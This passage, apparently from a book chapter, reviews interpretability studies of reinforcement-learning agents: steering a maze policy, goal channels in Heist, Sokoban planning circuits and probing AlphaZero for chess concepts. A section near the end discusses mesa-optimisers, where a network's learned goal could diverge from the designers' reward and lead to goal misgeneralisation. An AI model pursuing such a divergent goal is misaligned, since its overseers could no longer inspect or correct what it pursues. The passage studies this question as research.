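Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of Langosco's maze agents. Its network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. The agent trained on 100,000 mazes in which the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares in the top-right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

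Mini and colleagues first tried to predict whether the agent would go to the cheese or the corner. They collected about 5,200 mazes in which the routes to the two separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple formula based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which shouldn't matter to an agent that can't walk through walls. It improved the prediction even when the formula already included the number of steps to the cheese, so the agent may be attracted to cheese that looks close. Mini and colleagues are more confident that the number of steps matters.

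They then looked at a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations. By moving the cheese around and inspecting pictures of the activations, they found 11 channels that were high wherever the cheese was. To test these channels, they replaced their activations with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, this should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Over 200 mazes, the replacement changed the agent's most likely action at the fork 11% of the time when the cheese was in the same place and 40% of the time when it was somewhere else.

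A broader measure gave a weaker result. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in the agent's action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Any other maze |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 channels chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the cheese matters for the cheese channels and not for the random ones, as expected. But most of the effect remains when the cheese stays in the same place, so the channels seem to carry other information about the maze as well. Mini and colleagues concede that the effects are weaker than they would expect if their account were entirely accurate. The changes are small partly because the average includes many squares where the agent would go the same way wherever the cheese was.

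### Steering with one activation

In one experiment, Mini and colleagues changed just one of the layer's 32,768 activations. They set one position in one cheese channel to 5.5, and the agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

Changing the channels gave only partial control over the agent. The researchers measured this control by taking the shortest route to a chosen square and calculating the geometric mean of the probabilities that the agent would take each correct step. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, this per-step probability averaged 0.647 over all squares when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. At 0.65 a step, an agent has only about a 1% chance of making ten correct moves in a row. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were the hardest to steer the agent towards.

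Real cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits did. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network also tracks cheese in ways they didn't find, much as the *CoinRun* network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

They also recorded the layer's activations in a maze with and without cheese and took the difference, which they called the cheese vector. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a second vector, for the top-right corner, drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it had no effect. If either vector simply set how strongly the agent was drawn to something, both adding and subtracting it should have had an effect.

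Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representing a goal. Their results fit a more modest description at least as well: the channels represent where the cheese is, and later layers determine whether the policy goes there. Even under that description, the network uses a concept that a person would recognise, the location of the cheese.

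### An agent with several goals

A later master's thesis studied *Heist*, a maze game in which the agent has to reach a gem. To get there, it collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, and opens the matching locks. The network had five convolutional layers, as Hilton and colleagues' did, and trained on an unlimited supply of random levels.

The first layer had some channels specific to one kind of object, as a blue-key channel would be, but the later convolutional layers used the same channels for every object. The evidence comes from one recorded walk through a T-shaped maze, with the object at the end swapped. In the third and fourth layers examined, a channel's average activation followed almost the same curve over the walk whichever object was there, though the curve was higher for some objects than others (the average correlations were 0.96 and 0.93).

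The locations of the negative activations seem to explain this. Strongly negative regions marked the parts of the maze the agent still had to visit, and each time it collected an object, the activations around that object rose towards zero. In one channel, the mean activation rose from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 near the end.

One test of this used a cross-shaped maze with no locks and a different object in each arm. Setting the activations to zero in three arms sent the agent to the fourth every time, although nothing blocked its way to the others. When the objects were shuffled, the agent still avoided the arms where the activations were zero, whatever was in them. Thirteen of the 32 channels were enough for this effect. Zero is a normal value for these activations, which makes the result more convincing than one obtained by forcing a channel far outside its usual range.

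So the network seems to have a concept something like "still to be visited". A person can easily understand it but might not have thought to train a probe for it. The author noticed it by following the activations through whole games, since a single screen doesn't show them rising.

A much cruder change also redirected the agent, which shows that people can steer a network without understanding why the steering works. The agent normally went for the blue key first in 93% of trials in the cross-shaped maze. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key first in 94%. This makes sense if activations rise as the agent completes its tasks, because the raised activations would then resemble those from a later stage of the game. But subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52% of trials, and the thesis has no firm explanation for that. There was also no reliable way to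 predict which number would lead to which key.

*Heist* complicates the diversity hypothesis. Its levels varied endlessly, yet in the later layers the keys shared channels instead of each having its own. Superposition doesn't seem to be the reason, because sparse autoencoders with four times as many features as the layer had channels found the same sharing. The agent played about as well with the reconstructed activations as with the originals, so the autoencoders hadn't missed much that it needed. One possible explanation is that the order of the keys never varied, so under the hypothesis the network would not need to represent each key as a separate goal. Training an agent on a version with a random order would test this. Repeating the study on other networks would also be useful, since most of the results come from a single snapshot of one network.

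### Giving each unit a formula

All these studies started with a person looking at activations and having an idea about what they represented. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) automated that step in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using networks that play blackjack or land a simulated spacecraft. They wrote a list of simple yes-or-no concepts, such as "the player's total is 17" or "the left leg is touching the ground". For each of the 64 units in a layer, a search program then combined up to five of these concepts with "and", "or" and "not" to find the formula that best matched when the unit was active.

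The score for a match is the number of situations where the unit is active *and* the formula is true, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. In blackjack, one unit matched "the player's total is 17 to 21" with a score of 0.92, and another matched "the dealer shows 7 to 10" with 0.89. In the landing task, one unit was active when either leg touched the ground. Blackjack players would recognise both blackjack concepts, because they mostly use their own total and the dealer's card to decide whether to take another card.

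Some high scores mean little. One blackjack unit scored 0.89 for "the player's total is not 9, 10 or 11", which is true most of the time. If a unit is active in 90% of situations and an unrelated formula is true in 90%, they will score about 0.82 by chance. A person could check some other formulas but would probably not recognise them as concepts. The formula for a unit that helps to fire the spacecraft's left engine is roughly "the craft is tilted far to one side, or it is not tilted far to the other side, is not slightly left of centre, and is either well to the right or moving sideways within a certain range of speeds".

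Jiang and colleagues then made a formula false by lowering the player's total from 20 to 14. The "17 to 21" unit switched off, and the network asked for another card instead of stopping. They take this to confirm that the unit's concept drives the decision. But any competent player would ask for another card with 14, whether or not this unit affected the decision. Because they changed the game rather than the unit itself, the experiment can't separate this unit's effect from that of the other 63. Forcing the unit off while keeping the total at 20 would have been a better test.

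Blackjack is also so simple that nobody needs to look inside the network to know its policy. The game has at most 420 situations, given 21 possible totals, ten dealer cards and a yes-or-no fact about aces, so a table of the network's choice in each would describe its policy completely.

### Sorting play into skills

People describe play in terms of skills as well as objects. In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) trained agents on four games, adding a module that sorts each moment of play into one of eight clusters. In *Ninja*, where the agent jumps between ledges to reach a mushroom, one cluster consisted of moments when the agent was preparing to jump to a higher ledge, and another of moments before a jump to a ledge at the same height or lower.

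Fifteen people watched clips from the clusters in three of the games and rated statements such as "The clips of each cluster match the given skill description". The average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.5 out of 5. The published scores don't include ratings of clips sorted in some other way, so it's hard to know how much of this agreement comes from the descriptions the raters read.

Zhang and colleagues showed that an agent can organise its play into skills that people recognise without scoring noticeably worse. Their evidence is weaker for their conclusion that these networks group situations by meaning on their own, because the module was trained together with the agent, encouraged tighter clusters and passed the cluster's number back to the policy. When they mapped the activations of an ordinary agent without the module, they saw no clear clusters.

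The researchers also found a mistake by looking at the clusters. The cluster for "go to the mushroom" seemed to depend on the wall at the right-hand edge of the level rather than the mushroom. In one game where the wall was in view but the mushroom wasn't, the agent walked back and forth on a ledge for a long time. This resembles the confusion between the coin and the end of the level, on a smaller scale.

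### Sparse autoencoders on *Ms. Pacman*

A sparse autoencoder can produce candidate features without anyone listing concepts first. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie trained one on a small deep Q-network that played *Ms. Pacman* and had just under 880,000 parameters. A deep Q-network estimates the future reward for each possible action and takes the action with the highest estimate. The autoencoder represented the 512 activations of the network's last hidden layer using at most 50 features at a time from a dictionary of 2,048.

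One of the features was active in about 1% of frames, when the player was moving left along the bottom of the screen. It made the agent more likely to carry on or turn upwards and less likely to turn back, which is sensible because the player has just eaten the dots behind it. Another was active when the player was losing its last life. It favoured moving the joystick up and to the right, although the game ignores the joystick at that point.

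DuPlessie finds it interesting that the network learned this second concept, which can't improve the score. The reason may be that a Q-network is trained to predict future points, and detecting that the game is over lets it correctly predict that there won't be any more. A probe would easily find this feature, and it does affect the joystick, but removing it wouldn't change the score of any game.

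About 80% of the dictionary was never used. The roughly 410 live features are fewer than the layer's 512 units, so they are no evidence that the network stores more features than it has units. With so few live features, the average one was active in about 12% of frames, and DuPlessie considers features active more than 10% of the time unlikely to be interpretable. Many were active much less often than the average, but DuPlessie examined only several features by hand, so the share a person could name is unknown.

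DuPlessie's follow-up, *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, repeated the procedure on 24 networks whose average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411 points. DuPlessie reports that 70% to 85% of features were unused, and that the best players tended to have a middling number of unused features. DuPlessie suggests that this may reflect the "true" number of features the game requires. That is a guess based on 24 networks and one game, and a count of features can't show whether any of them means something to a person.

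More recent work tries to tie the features to the agent's decisions while training the autoencoder. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes this approach for an agent that plays a game with shapes and buckets. The training rewards features that reconstruct the activations and also predict the agent's score for each action. The researchers compare the features with a list of human concepts and measure precision, which is how often a concept holds when a feature is active. Some of the concepts, such as which shape the agent selects, are part of the action itself. A feature that matches one of these shows what the agent has decided to do but doesn't explain the decision.

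## Can a policy's plan be read from its weights?

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked squares called targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. In general the puzzle is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems described earlier. Good players think many pushes ahead. If a network does something similar, it should contain a plan, which is a more elaborate concept than "coin here".

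The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets on a 10 × 10 board whose outer squares are walls. The agent loses 0.1 points per move, gains 1 for each box it pushes onto a target, loses 1 for each box it pushes off one, and gains 10 for finishing the level.

Guez and colleagues introduced the network's design, called DRC, in 2019. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a version with 1,285,125 parameters for about two billion moves. Two convolutional layers process the picture of the board and pass the result to three recurrent layers, which keep their activations from one move to the next. Each recurrent layer has 32 channels, with one activation per square in each channel. The network runs the three layers in order three times before every move, and the output of the third layer goes back into the first. A final part, with about 0.8 million of the parameters, turns the last layer's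 activations into a move and a value estimate. Training was model-free, so the network received neither the rules nor a method for searching through moves.

Guez and colleagues suspected that these networks plan, because they solve more levels when given extra computation at the start. Researchers provide the extra computation by showing the network the first screen several times before letting the agent move. With six of these "thinking steps", Taufeeque and colleagues' network solved 81.3% of medium-difficulty levels, up from 76.6%, and 49.7% of hard ones, up from 42.8%. But this improvement doesn't show what the network computes during those steps.

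### An arrow on every square

Bush and colleagues trained a separate network of the same design for 250 million moves. They probed it for two concepts at each square of the board, the box-push direction described earlier and the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square (or "never").

The probes did far better than probes trained on the picture of the board. Adding the activations from the eight neighbouring squares made little difference, so the network seems to store what will happen on a square at that square. The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets.

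The arrows also changed while the network was computing. Some routes grew forwards from a box, others grew backwards from a target, and several could grow at once. In one level, the arrows first showed a route for a box down through a corridor to a target. Pushing the box into the corridor would have blocked the agent's way to the far side of the box, where it needed to be for the next push. A few rounds of computation later, the arrows showed a longer route that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five moves, the probes' predictions kept improving over the 15 extra rounds.

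Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. The corridor example is inconclusive evidence of evaluation, because the better route might simply have taken longer to appear. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) restates these findings as a list of criteria, one of which is that the network revises blocked or inferior routes.

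To test whether the agent acts on its plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares of the short route, and a direction leading along the long route to one square at its start. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way. They ran 200 levels of each type, made from 25 originals by rotation and reflection, and repeated everything with random directions:

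| Route the researchers tried to change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The probe directions clearly did better than the random ones. For the agent's route, the random results had standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points. Some random directions must therefore have redirected the agent quite often, so a comparison with only one could have been very misleading.

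The network also began to benefit from waiting at about the same point in training that the arrows appeared. Over the first 50 million moves, versions of the network with more accurate arrows gained more from thinking steps.

### Fifty moves ahead, and pacing to gain time

Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on their own network. Their probe for box directions correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 moves ahead. Half of the training levels take 30 moves or fewer to solve, so the network often holds a route for the whole level.

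They tested their probes on hard standard levels instead of specially designed ones. The table shows how well four probes predicted their concepts and how often changing a concept changed the agent's move as intended. Prediction is measured by F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most cases of its concept and raises few false alarms.

| Probe | Prediction (F1) | Intervention worked, average | Intervention worked, best case |
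|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The "best case" counts an intervention as successful if the researchers could make the box move in at least one of the three other directions without obviously ruining the level. This seems fair, since interventions tended to fail when the push would have trapped a box. Even in the best case, altering "next box to move" rarely worked, although a probe could predict that concept better than it could predict the agent's direction.

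The two studies seem to disagree about how easily the agent's route can be redirected. Bush and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time, while Taufeeque and colleagues hardly ever did. Differences between the levels probably explain much of this. In the levels Bush and colleagues used for this test, the agent had to walk a long way before it reached any boxes. In ordinary levels it spends much of its time pushing boxes, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan for the boxes then takes priority. So a concept can matter a great deal in some situations and hardly at all in others.

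Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box. Each wasted move costs 0.1 points, so training should have removed this habit unless it was useful. They found 13,702 such circles in medium-difficulty levels, most of them in the first five moves, and suspected that the agent was gaining time to complete its plan. They had several reasons:

- The predicted plans were worse at the start of a circle than at the same point in other games, and their accuracy then improved about 60% faster per move.
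- Forcing the agent to wait for six moves at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.
- When researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent took the same route for at least the next 30 moves in at least 60% of levels.
- When they retrained the network with an option to stand still that cost less than moving, standing still replaced much of the circling.

Some circles may still be accidents, and the network may have no concept of stalling even though the agent stalls. A probe for "walking in a circle now" scored only 31%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes.

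*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applies Bush and colleagues' probes for the agent's moves to newer Sokoban networks. A network with four layers began with a more complete plan than one with two, but the two-layer network caught up over the next few moves and solved almost the same share of levels. It seems to have continued the same computation while the agent was moving.

### Reading the plan without a probe

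A probe combines many activations into one prediction, which makes it hard to see where the network keeps the plan. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found evidence that reading single channels might be simpler. They trained sparse autoencoders on the network, and every interpretable feature they found was already present in a single channel, usually at least as clearly as in the autoencoder.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, followed this up on the same network. They inspected all 96 channels of the three recurrent layers by hand and sorted them into groups:

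| What the channel shows | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Future path of a box, in one direction | 20 |
| Future path of the agent, in one direction | 10 |
| Paths in two or more directions combined | 29 |
| The agent's next move, at the agent's square | 4 |
| The agent's next move, copied to every square | 4 |
| Locations of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | 21 |

The first three groups make up the 59 "path channels". A "box right" channel, for example, is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. Some channels mark such squares with negative numbers, and many show the board shifted by a square or so, which the researchers corrected for. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover the period from 10 to 50 moves ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may cross the same square at different times and in different directions.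 The long-term channel can store the second push until the first is over.

If the path channels store the plan, the solve rate should fall when the network can't carry their contents from one move to the next. The researchers set the channels' stored values to zero before each move, so the network had to recompute them from the current screen. Resetting the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because there are more path channels, the researchers also reset a random 37 of them, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3%. Most of the long-term information is therefore in the path channels, but the other channels matter too.

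The labels are less precise than the table suggests. The researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from simple facts about the board and the moves to come. The average correlation was 66% for box channels, 48% for combined channels and 40% for channels with no label. A formula this simple misses a lot, so low correlations don't prove the labels wrong. But the difference between the combined and unlabelled channels is small, and some unlabelled ones probably also encode parts of the plan.

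### Why a probe can pick the wrong channels

Taufeeque and colleagues then changed individual channels to see whether the agent would make a different move:

| What they changed | Agent moved as intended |
|---|---|
| Next move, copied to every square | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box channels | 86.3% (± 2.1) |
| Agent channels | 53.2% (± 2.1) |
| Earlier probe for box direction | 82.5% (± 2.5) |
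| Earlier probe for agent direction | 20.7% (± 0.7) |

The near-perfect scores at the top are the least informative about planning, because those channels contain a decision the network has already made. The scores for the box and agent channels are more informative.

They conclude that the earlier probes found a representation that predicts the plan but doesn't fully match the one that causes the agent's moves. Suppose channel P affects the agent's moves and channel Q only rises and falls with P. A probe that gives each channel a weight of 1 would predict the plan well. To raise the probe's score by 6 with the smallest possible change, a researcher would add 3 to P and 3 to Q. The 3 added to Q wouldn't affect the moves, so adding all 6 to P would have twice the effect.

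This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is uneven. For boxes, the single channels beat the probe by only 3.8 percentage points, and the error ranges overlap, so there may be no real difference. For the agent's own route, the improvement is large (53.2% against 20.7%). Reading single channels is also useful regardless of the scores, because if a path sits in one channel, a researcher can look up the weights that lead into that channel and see how the path got there.

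### How the weights extend a path

Paths spread between neighbouring squares through convolutional filters, also called kernels. Let R(r, c) be the activation of the "box right" channel at row r and column c, and D(r, c) that of the "box down" channel. In an idealised form, three kinds of connection build the paths:

- forwards: R(r, c) receives w × R(r, c − 1)
- backwards: R(r, c) receives w × R(r, c + 1)
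- turning: D(r, c) receives v × R(r, c − 1)

The first means that if the agent is going to push a box right from one square, it may push it right again from the next. The second traces the path back to where the box could have come from. The third lets the path turn a corner. Because the weight w is larger than v, paths tend to go straight until something stops them. Taufeeque and colleagues call these "plan extension kernels". They encode a rule of Sokoban, that a box pushed right moves one square to the right, although nobody programmed that rule into the network.

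The weights that start a path are harder to read. The picture passes through two convolutional layers, and the weights of either one mean little alone. But there is no tanh or ReLU between the layers, so the researchers could multiply them together into one, just as multiplying by 2 and then by 3 is the same as multiplying by 6. The combined filters show which objects on the board activate a path channel.

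A small invented level shows how these parts work together. Walls surround it on all sides:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | agent | | | |
| **2** | | box | | |
| **3** | | | wall | wall |
| **4** | | | | target |

The solution is to push the box down twice and then right twice. Pushing it right first leads to a dead end, because walls block the way down from c2 and d2. In simplified form, and leaving out the "up" and "left" channels, the network would solve the level like this:

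1. **Start at the box and the target.** The box activates both "right" and "down" at b2. The target activates "right" at c4, because a box pushed right from c4 lands on it.
2. **Extend the paths.** "Right" spreads forwards from b2 to c2 and d2, and "down" spreads from b2 to b3. "Right" also spreads backwards from c4 to b4. A box pushed down from b3 arrives at b4, so the path from the box and the path from the target now meet.
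3. **Stop at walls.** A box at d2 can't go further right or down. The walls there make a negative contribution, and the activation of "right" at d2 falls below zero.
4. **Send the bad news back.** The backward connections copy negative numbers in the same way as positive ones. The negative value at d2 therefore lowers "right" at c2 and then at b2.
5. **Let the strongest path win.** Both directions are still active at b2, say "down" at 0.6 and "right" at 0.4. Channels for different directions reduce each other at the same square. If each loses half of the other's value, they become 0.4 and 0.1. After another round they are 0.35 and 0, counting anything negative as zero.

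In the real network, each direction also strengthens itself, so the winner doesn't fade away.

The network still has to turn the box's path into a move. To push the box down from b2, the agent must stand at b1, so the agent channels copy the "down" path one square higher. They also extend a path between the agent and that square. Other channels pick out the part of this path at the agent's square, here "right" at a1, and copy it across the board, where the final part of the network reads it. After the move, the new screen shows the agent at b1, which erases the completed step from the plan.

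### Testing the steps

Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these steps separately. To test the competition between paths, they used a level with two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. Normally one route soon suppressed the other. When they set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

To test the backtracking step, the researchers used a 20 × 20 level in which a path runs into a wall. When they made the negative activations near the wall positive, the network didn't abandon the path, and its plan went straight through the wall. They repeated the test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. Removing the negative value preserved the plan in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They think the short-term figure is lower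 because negative values also have other functions in those channels, such as suppressing rival directions.

The researchers also tested why the agent normally takes short routes. The path activations don't seem to record how long a route is. Paths grow by a limited number of squares at a time, so a short route usually connects first and then suppresses the others. To check this, the researchers gave the network two unfinished routes of 13 and 7 squares, each with two squares still to fill in. The network chose the longer one. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one. In this level, at least, the network chose the path that was closer to completion, though someone who had only watched the agent would probably have said that it prefers short routes.

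The weights are less regular than the formulas. The clean patterns mostly appear when researchers average over many kernels. Individual kernels often have the pattern shifted by a square or with an extra square or two, and some resemble it only weakly.

### The same algorithm in other networks and on larger boards

An explanation of one network might not apply to another, so Taufeeque and colleagues (ICLR 2026) also examined four networks trained from different random starting weights. Instead of slowly inspecting channels by hand, they used a program that labels each channel by how well it predicts future moves. They found 28 to 36 box and agent channels in each network, including both short-term and long-term ones. The averaged extension kernels had the same form, and most of the networks showed the pattern of competing directions.

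This is much stronger evidence than finding the concept in a single network, although the program's labels only partly matched those made by hand (an F1 score of 73.7% for box and agent channels). The comparison covers labels and weights, but not the ablations and interventions. Still, it suggests that someone who understands one of these networks has a good start on understanding the others, even though the channels are numbered differently in each.

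Larger boards provide another test. The network's final part accepts only 10 × 10 boards, but Taufeeque and colleagues had found in 2024 that a 135-parameter probe could replace it and choose the same move 77.9% of the time. With this replacement, the network solved 64 of 484 human-made levels that were larger than 10 squares in both directions. It also failed on some simple levels, such as a winding corridor that doubles back on itself, which it solved on boards up to 15 × 15 but not on larger ones, no matter how much time it had to compute.

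The reason was visible in the path channels, where activations faded as a path grew. On a 40 × 40 board, the plan couldn't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. After the researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the recurrent layers by 1.2, the network solved the winding corridor on boards up to 25 × 25. It also solved a version of the backtracking level at 40 × 40, which it had previously managed only at 20 × 20.

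Such a small change could matter because its effect compounds with each step. If each step of a path had 0.9 times the strength of the one before, the strength would fall to 35% of its starting value after ten squares and 4% after 30. Multiplying 0.9 by 1.2 gives 1.08, so the path would no longer fade. A larger factor would strengthen wrong paths too. The paper's main text credits the 40 × 40 solution to a factor of 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows that with a factor of 1.4 the network gets stuck in a loop, unable to abandon a bad route.

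If changing weights based on an explanation fixes a failure, that is good evidence that the explanation is at least partly right. But the researchers found that scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well than scaling all the recurrent weights, which suggests that the path channels don't do all the planning.

### Does the network search?

The 2024 and 2025 papers give different impressions of whether the network searches for a plan or just produces one. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't do this. They found no sign that it held several plans at once. A probe could read the network's overall value estimate, but they found no separate values for competing plans. The number of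 thinking steps the network needed for a level also had little relation to the amount of work A*, a standard search algorithm, needed to solve it.

Bush and colleagues, by contrast, likened the process to a parallel search from both ends. The 2025 analysis supports them on two points, since it found that competing paths are active at once and that a mechanism selects the strongest. The earlier attempt to find values may have failed because the strengths belong to individual squares and directions, not to whole plans.

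Whether the network *evaluates* its plans is less clear. It rejects a path that hits a wall, which is a prediction about what would happen. Among paths that work, it tends to select whichever connects first, which is only indirectly related to how many points the path would earn. By the 2024 definition, this is search with a very crude form of evaluation. It also looks quite different from A*, which explores partial solutions one at a time and tracks their length, so it's not surprising that the levels that are difficult for one differ from those that are difficult for the other.

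### Is it a mesa-optimiser?

Training optimises a network's weights to increase the reward. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" for a trained network that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They worried that this goal might differ from the one the designers rewarded, which could lead to the goal misgeneralisation described earlier.

*Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about the 2024 work, already called the Sokoban network a mesa-optimiser. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote that their analysis settles whether mesa-optimisers that act in an environment exist. They point to the planning process and to what they regard as a learned value function in the path channels. They argue that this value function differs from the reward because the reward subtracts 0.1 points for every move, while the path activations don't reflect a path's length. They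 describe the difference as benign.

The planning process is the stronger half of the argument that the network is a mesa-optimiser. The network builds possible routes to a target, drops those that fail and acts on one that succeeds. Intervening on these routes changes what the agent does. The network counts as a mesa-optimiser if this kind of planning is sufficient.

The case for a learned goal is weaker. The same paper says elsewhere only that the path activations "bear similarities" to a value function. These activations ignore a path's length and depend partly on which path connects first, so they are a poor measure of how good a plan is. In the experiment where the network chose the longer route, the researchers had to fill in most of each route themselves. The result shows that the mechanism can depart from what the reward favors, but not that the agent pursues a different goal in ordinary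 play.

A broad definition would also include very simple systems. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, an account of earlier work at the same organisation, FAR AI, describes a network that fills in a maze's dead ends until only the route remains. The account calls it "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that its range of goals is too limited to reveal much about more capable systems. The Sokoban network does more, since it has to coordinate four boxes and avoid irreversible mistakes. But its goal also seems to be largely built into the weights that start paths at targets. Nobody has shown that it represents "boxes on targets" as a goal separately from the procedure for getting them there. A researcher would need such a separate representation to inspect the goal or replace it with another.

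### What remains unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues call their work a partial reverse-engineering. They explain how the network plans a route for each box, but not how it decides when to switch between boxes. The agent sometimes pushes one of the four boxes a few times, moves to another and then returns to the first, which can save walking. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle sometimes changes which plan the network chooses, for no reason they can identify.

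The step-by-step account also doesn't explain some of the agent's mistakes. In one level described in the 2024 paper, the agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target. Paths that grow separately from each box could easily conflict in this way, but something must normally prevent it, since the network solves 99.3% of the easiest set of levels.

Some of the simplifications leave out parts that matter. Each recurrent layer has a second set of stored values, called the cell state, which the researchers mostly ignored. Replacing these values with their average at the start of each move lowered the solve rate by about 21%. The researchers reasonably say most levels don't depend on the cell state, but a complete explanation would have to include it.

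The network's design may also have helped make the algorithm easy to find. DRC gives every square its own activations and applies the same weights to each, so a channel can represent a path on the board square by square, and one rule can work for all 100 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues also found a plan in a ResNet, a network without memory that had 3.07 million parameters. A probe predicted the ResNet's box moves about as well as DRC's, but the ResNet computed its plan again for every screen, mostly in its early and middle layers. They haven't traced the ResNet's algorithm, which could be quite different.

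The Sokoban network challenges Lillicrap and Kording's doubt that a network trained on a complicated task would have a short description that a person could use. The main steps of its algorithm fit on a page, and researchers can use them to predict what happens when they change particular weights. Nobody yet knows how much of the network's skill these steps account for. Taufeeque and colleagues could find out by writing the steps as an ordinary program and comparing the share of medium-difficulty levels it solves with the network's 76.6%.

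## Does a superhuman board-game player use human concepts?

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. It had the rules but no human games to copy, so any human concept inside it must have come from the game. Chess also gives researchers more concepts to look for than a maze or a box puzzle does, because players have spent centuries naming what matters in a position, such as forks, pins and king safety.

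The program combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value estimate, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The search explores possible continuations, using the probabilities to choose which moves to try and the value estimates to assess the positions it reaches. Training adjusts the network to predict which move the search will select and who will win.

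AlphaZero is superhuman when its neural network and search work together. Most of the studies below switch off the search and examine the network alone, which is a weaker player. Superhuman play doesn't require superhuman concepts. Conventional chess engines beat every human using formulas that people wrote, because they apply those formulas to an enormous number of positions.

### Probing AlphaZero for chess concepts

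In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human concepts in the network at many stages of its training. The team included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that uses formulas to score features such as material (the pieces each side has), mobility, king safety and threats, then adds these scores to get a total for the position. They wrote another 116 themselves, including forks, pins and many features of pawn structure.

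AlphaZero's network has 20 layers with 16,384 activations each. For each concept, layer and stage of training, the researchers fitted a linear probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others. A penalty pushed most of the probe's weights to zero, which made it harder for the probe to memorise positions. For comparison, they fitted some probes that used the board itself as input instead of the activations, and others that predicted random numbers instead of concepts.

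They scored probes for numerical concepts by r²:

r² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1. At 0.75, the probe's typical error is half the error from always guessing the average.

The probes could read many concepts far better from the trained network than from the board, but not always in the same layers:

| Concept | How well a probe could read it |
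|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | r² above 0.75 after ten layers, from 64,000 training steps onwards |
| Opponent threatens checkmate | Improves all the way through the network |
| Threats; difference in piece counts | Best in an early layer, then much worse |
| Number of pawns on the same colour squares as a bishop | Poor even in the best layer |

The checkmate result suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead without the search, since it has to consider what the opponent could do next. The network may use the concepts that fade in later layers as intermediate results and then discard them, or it may store them in a form that a linear probe can't read. A researcher who examined only the last layer, as Zahavy and colleagues did with Atari networks, could miss them.

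Most of the poorly predicted concepts involved pawns, and a few scored close to zero everywhere. There are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, and the few activations a probe can use may be too few to represent them all. The low scores therefore don't show that AlphaZero ignores pawn structure.

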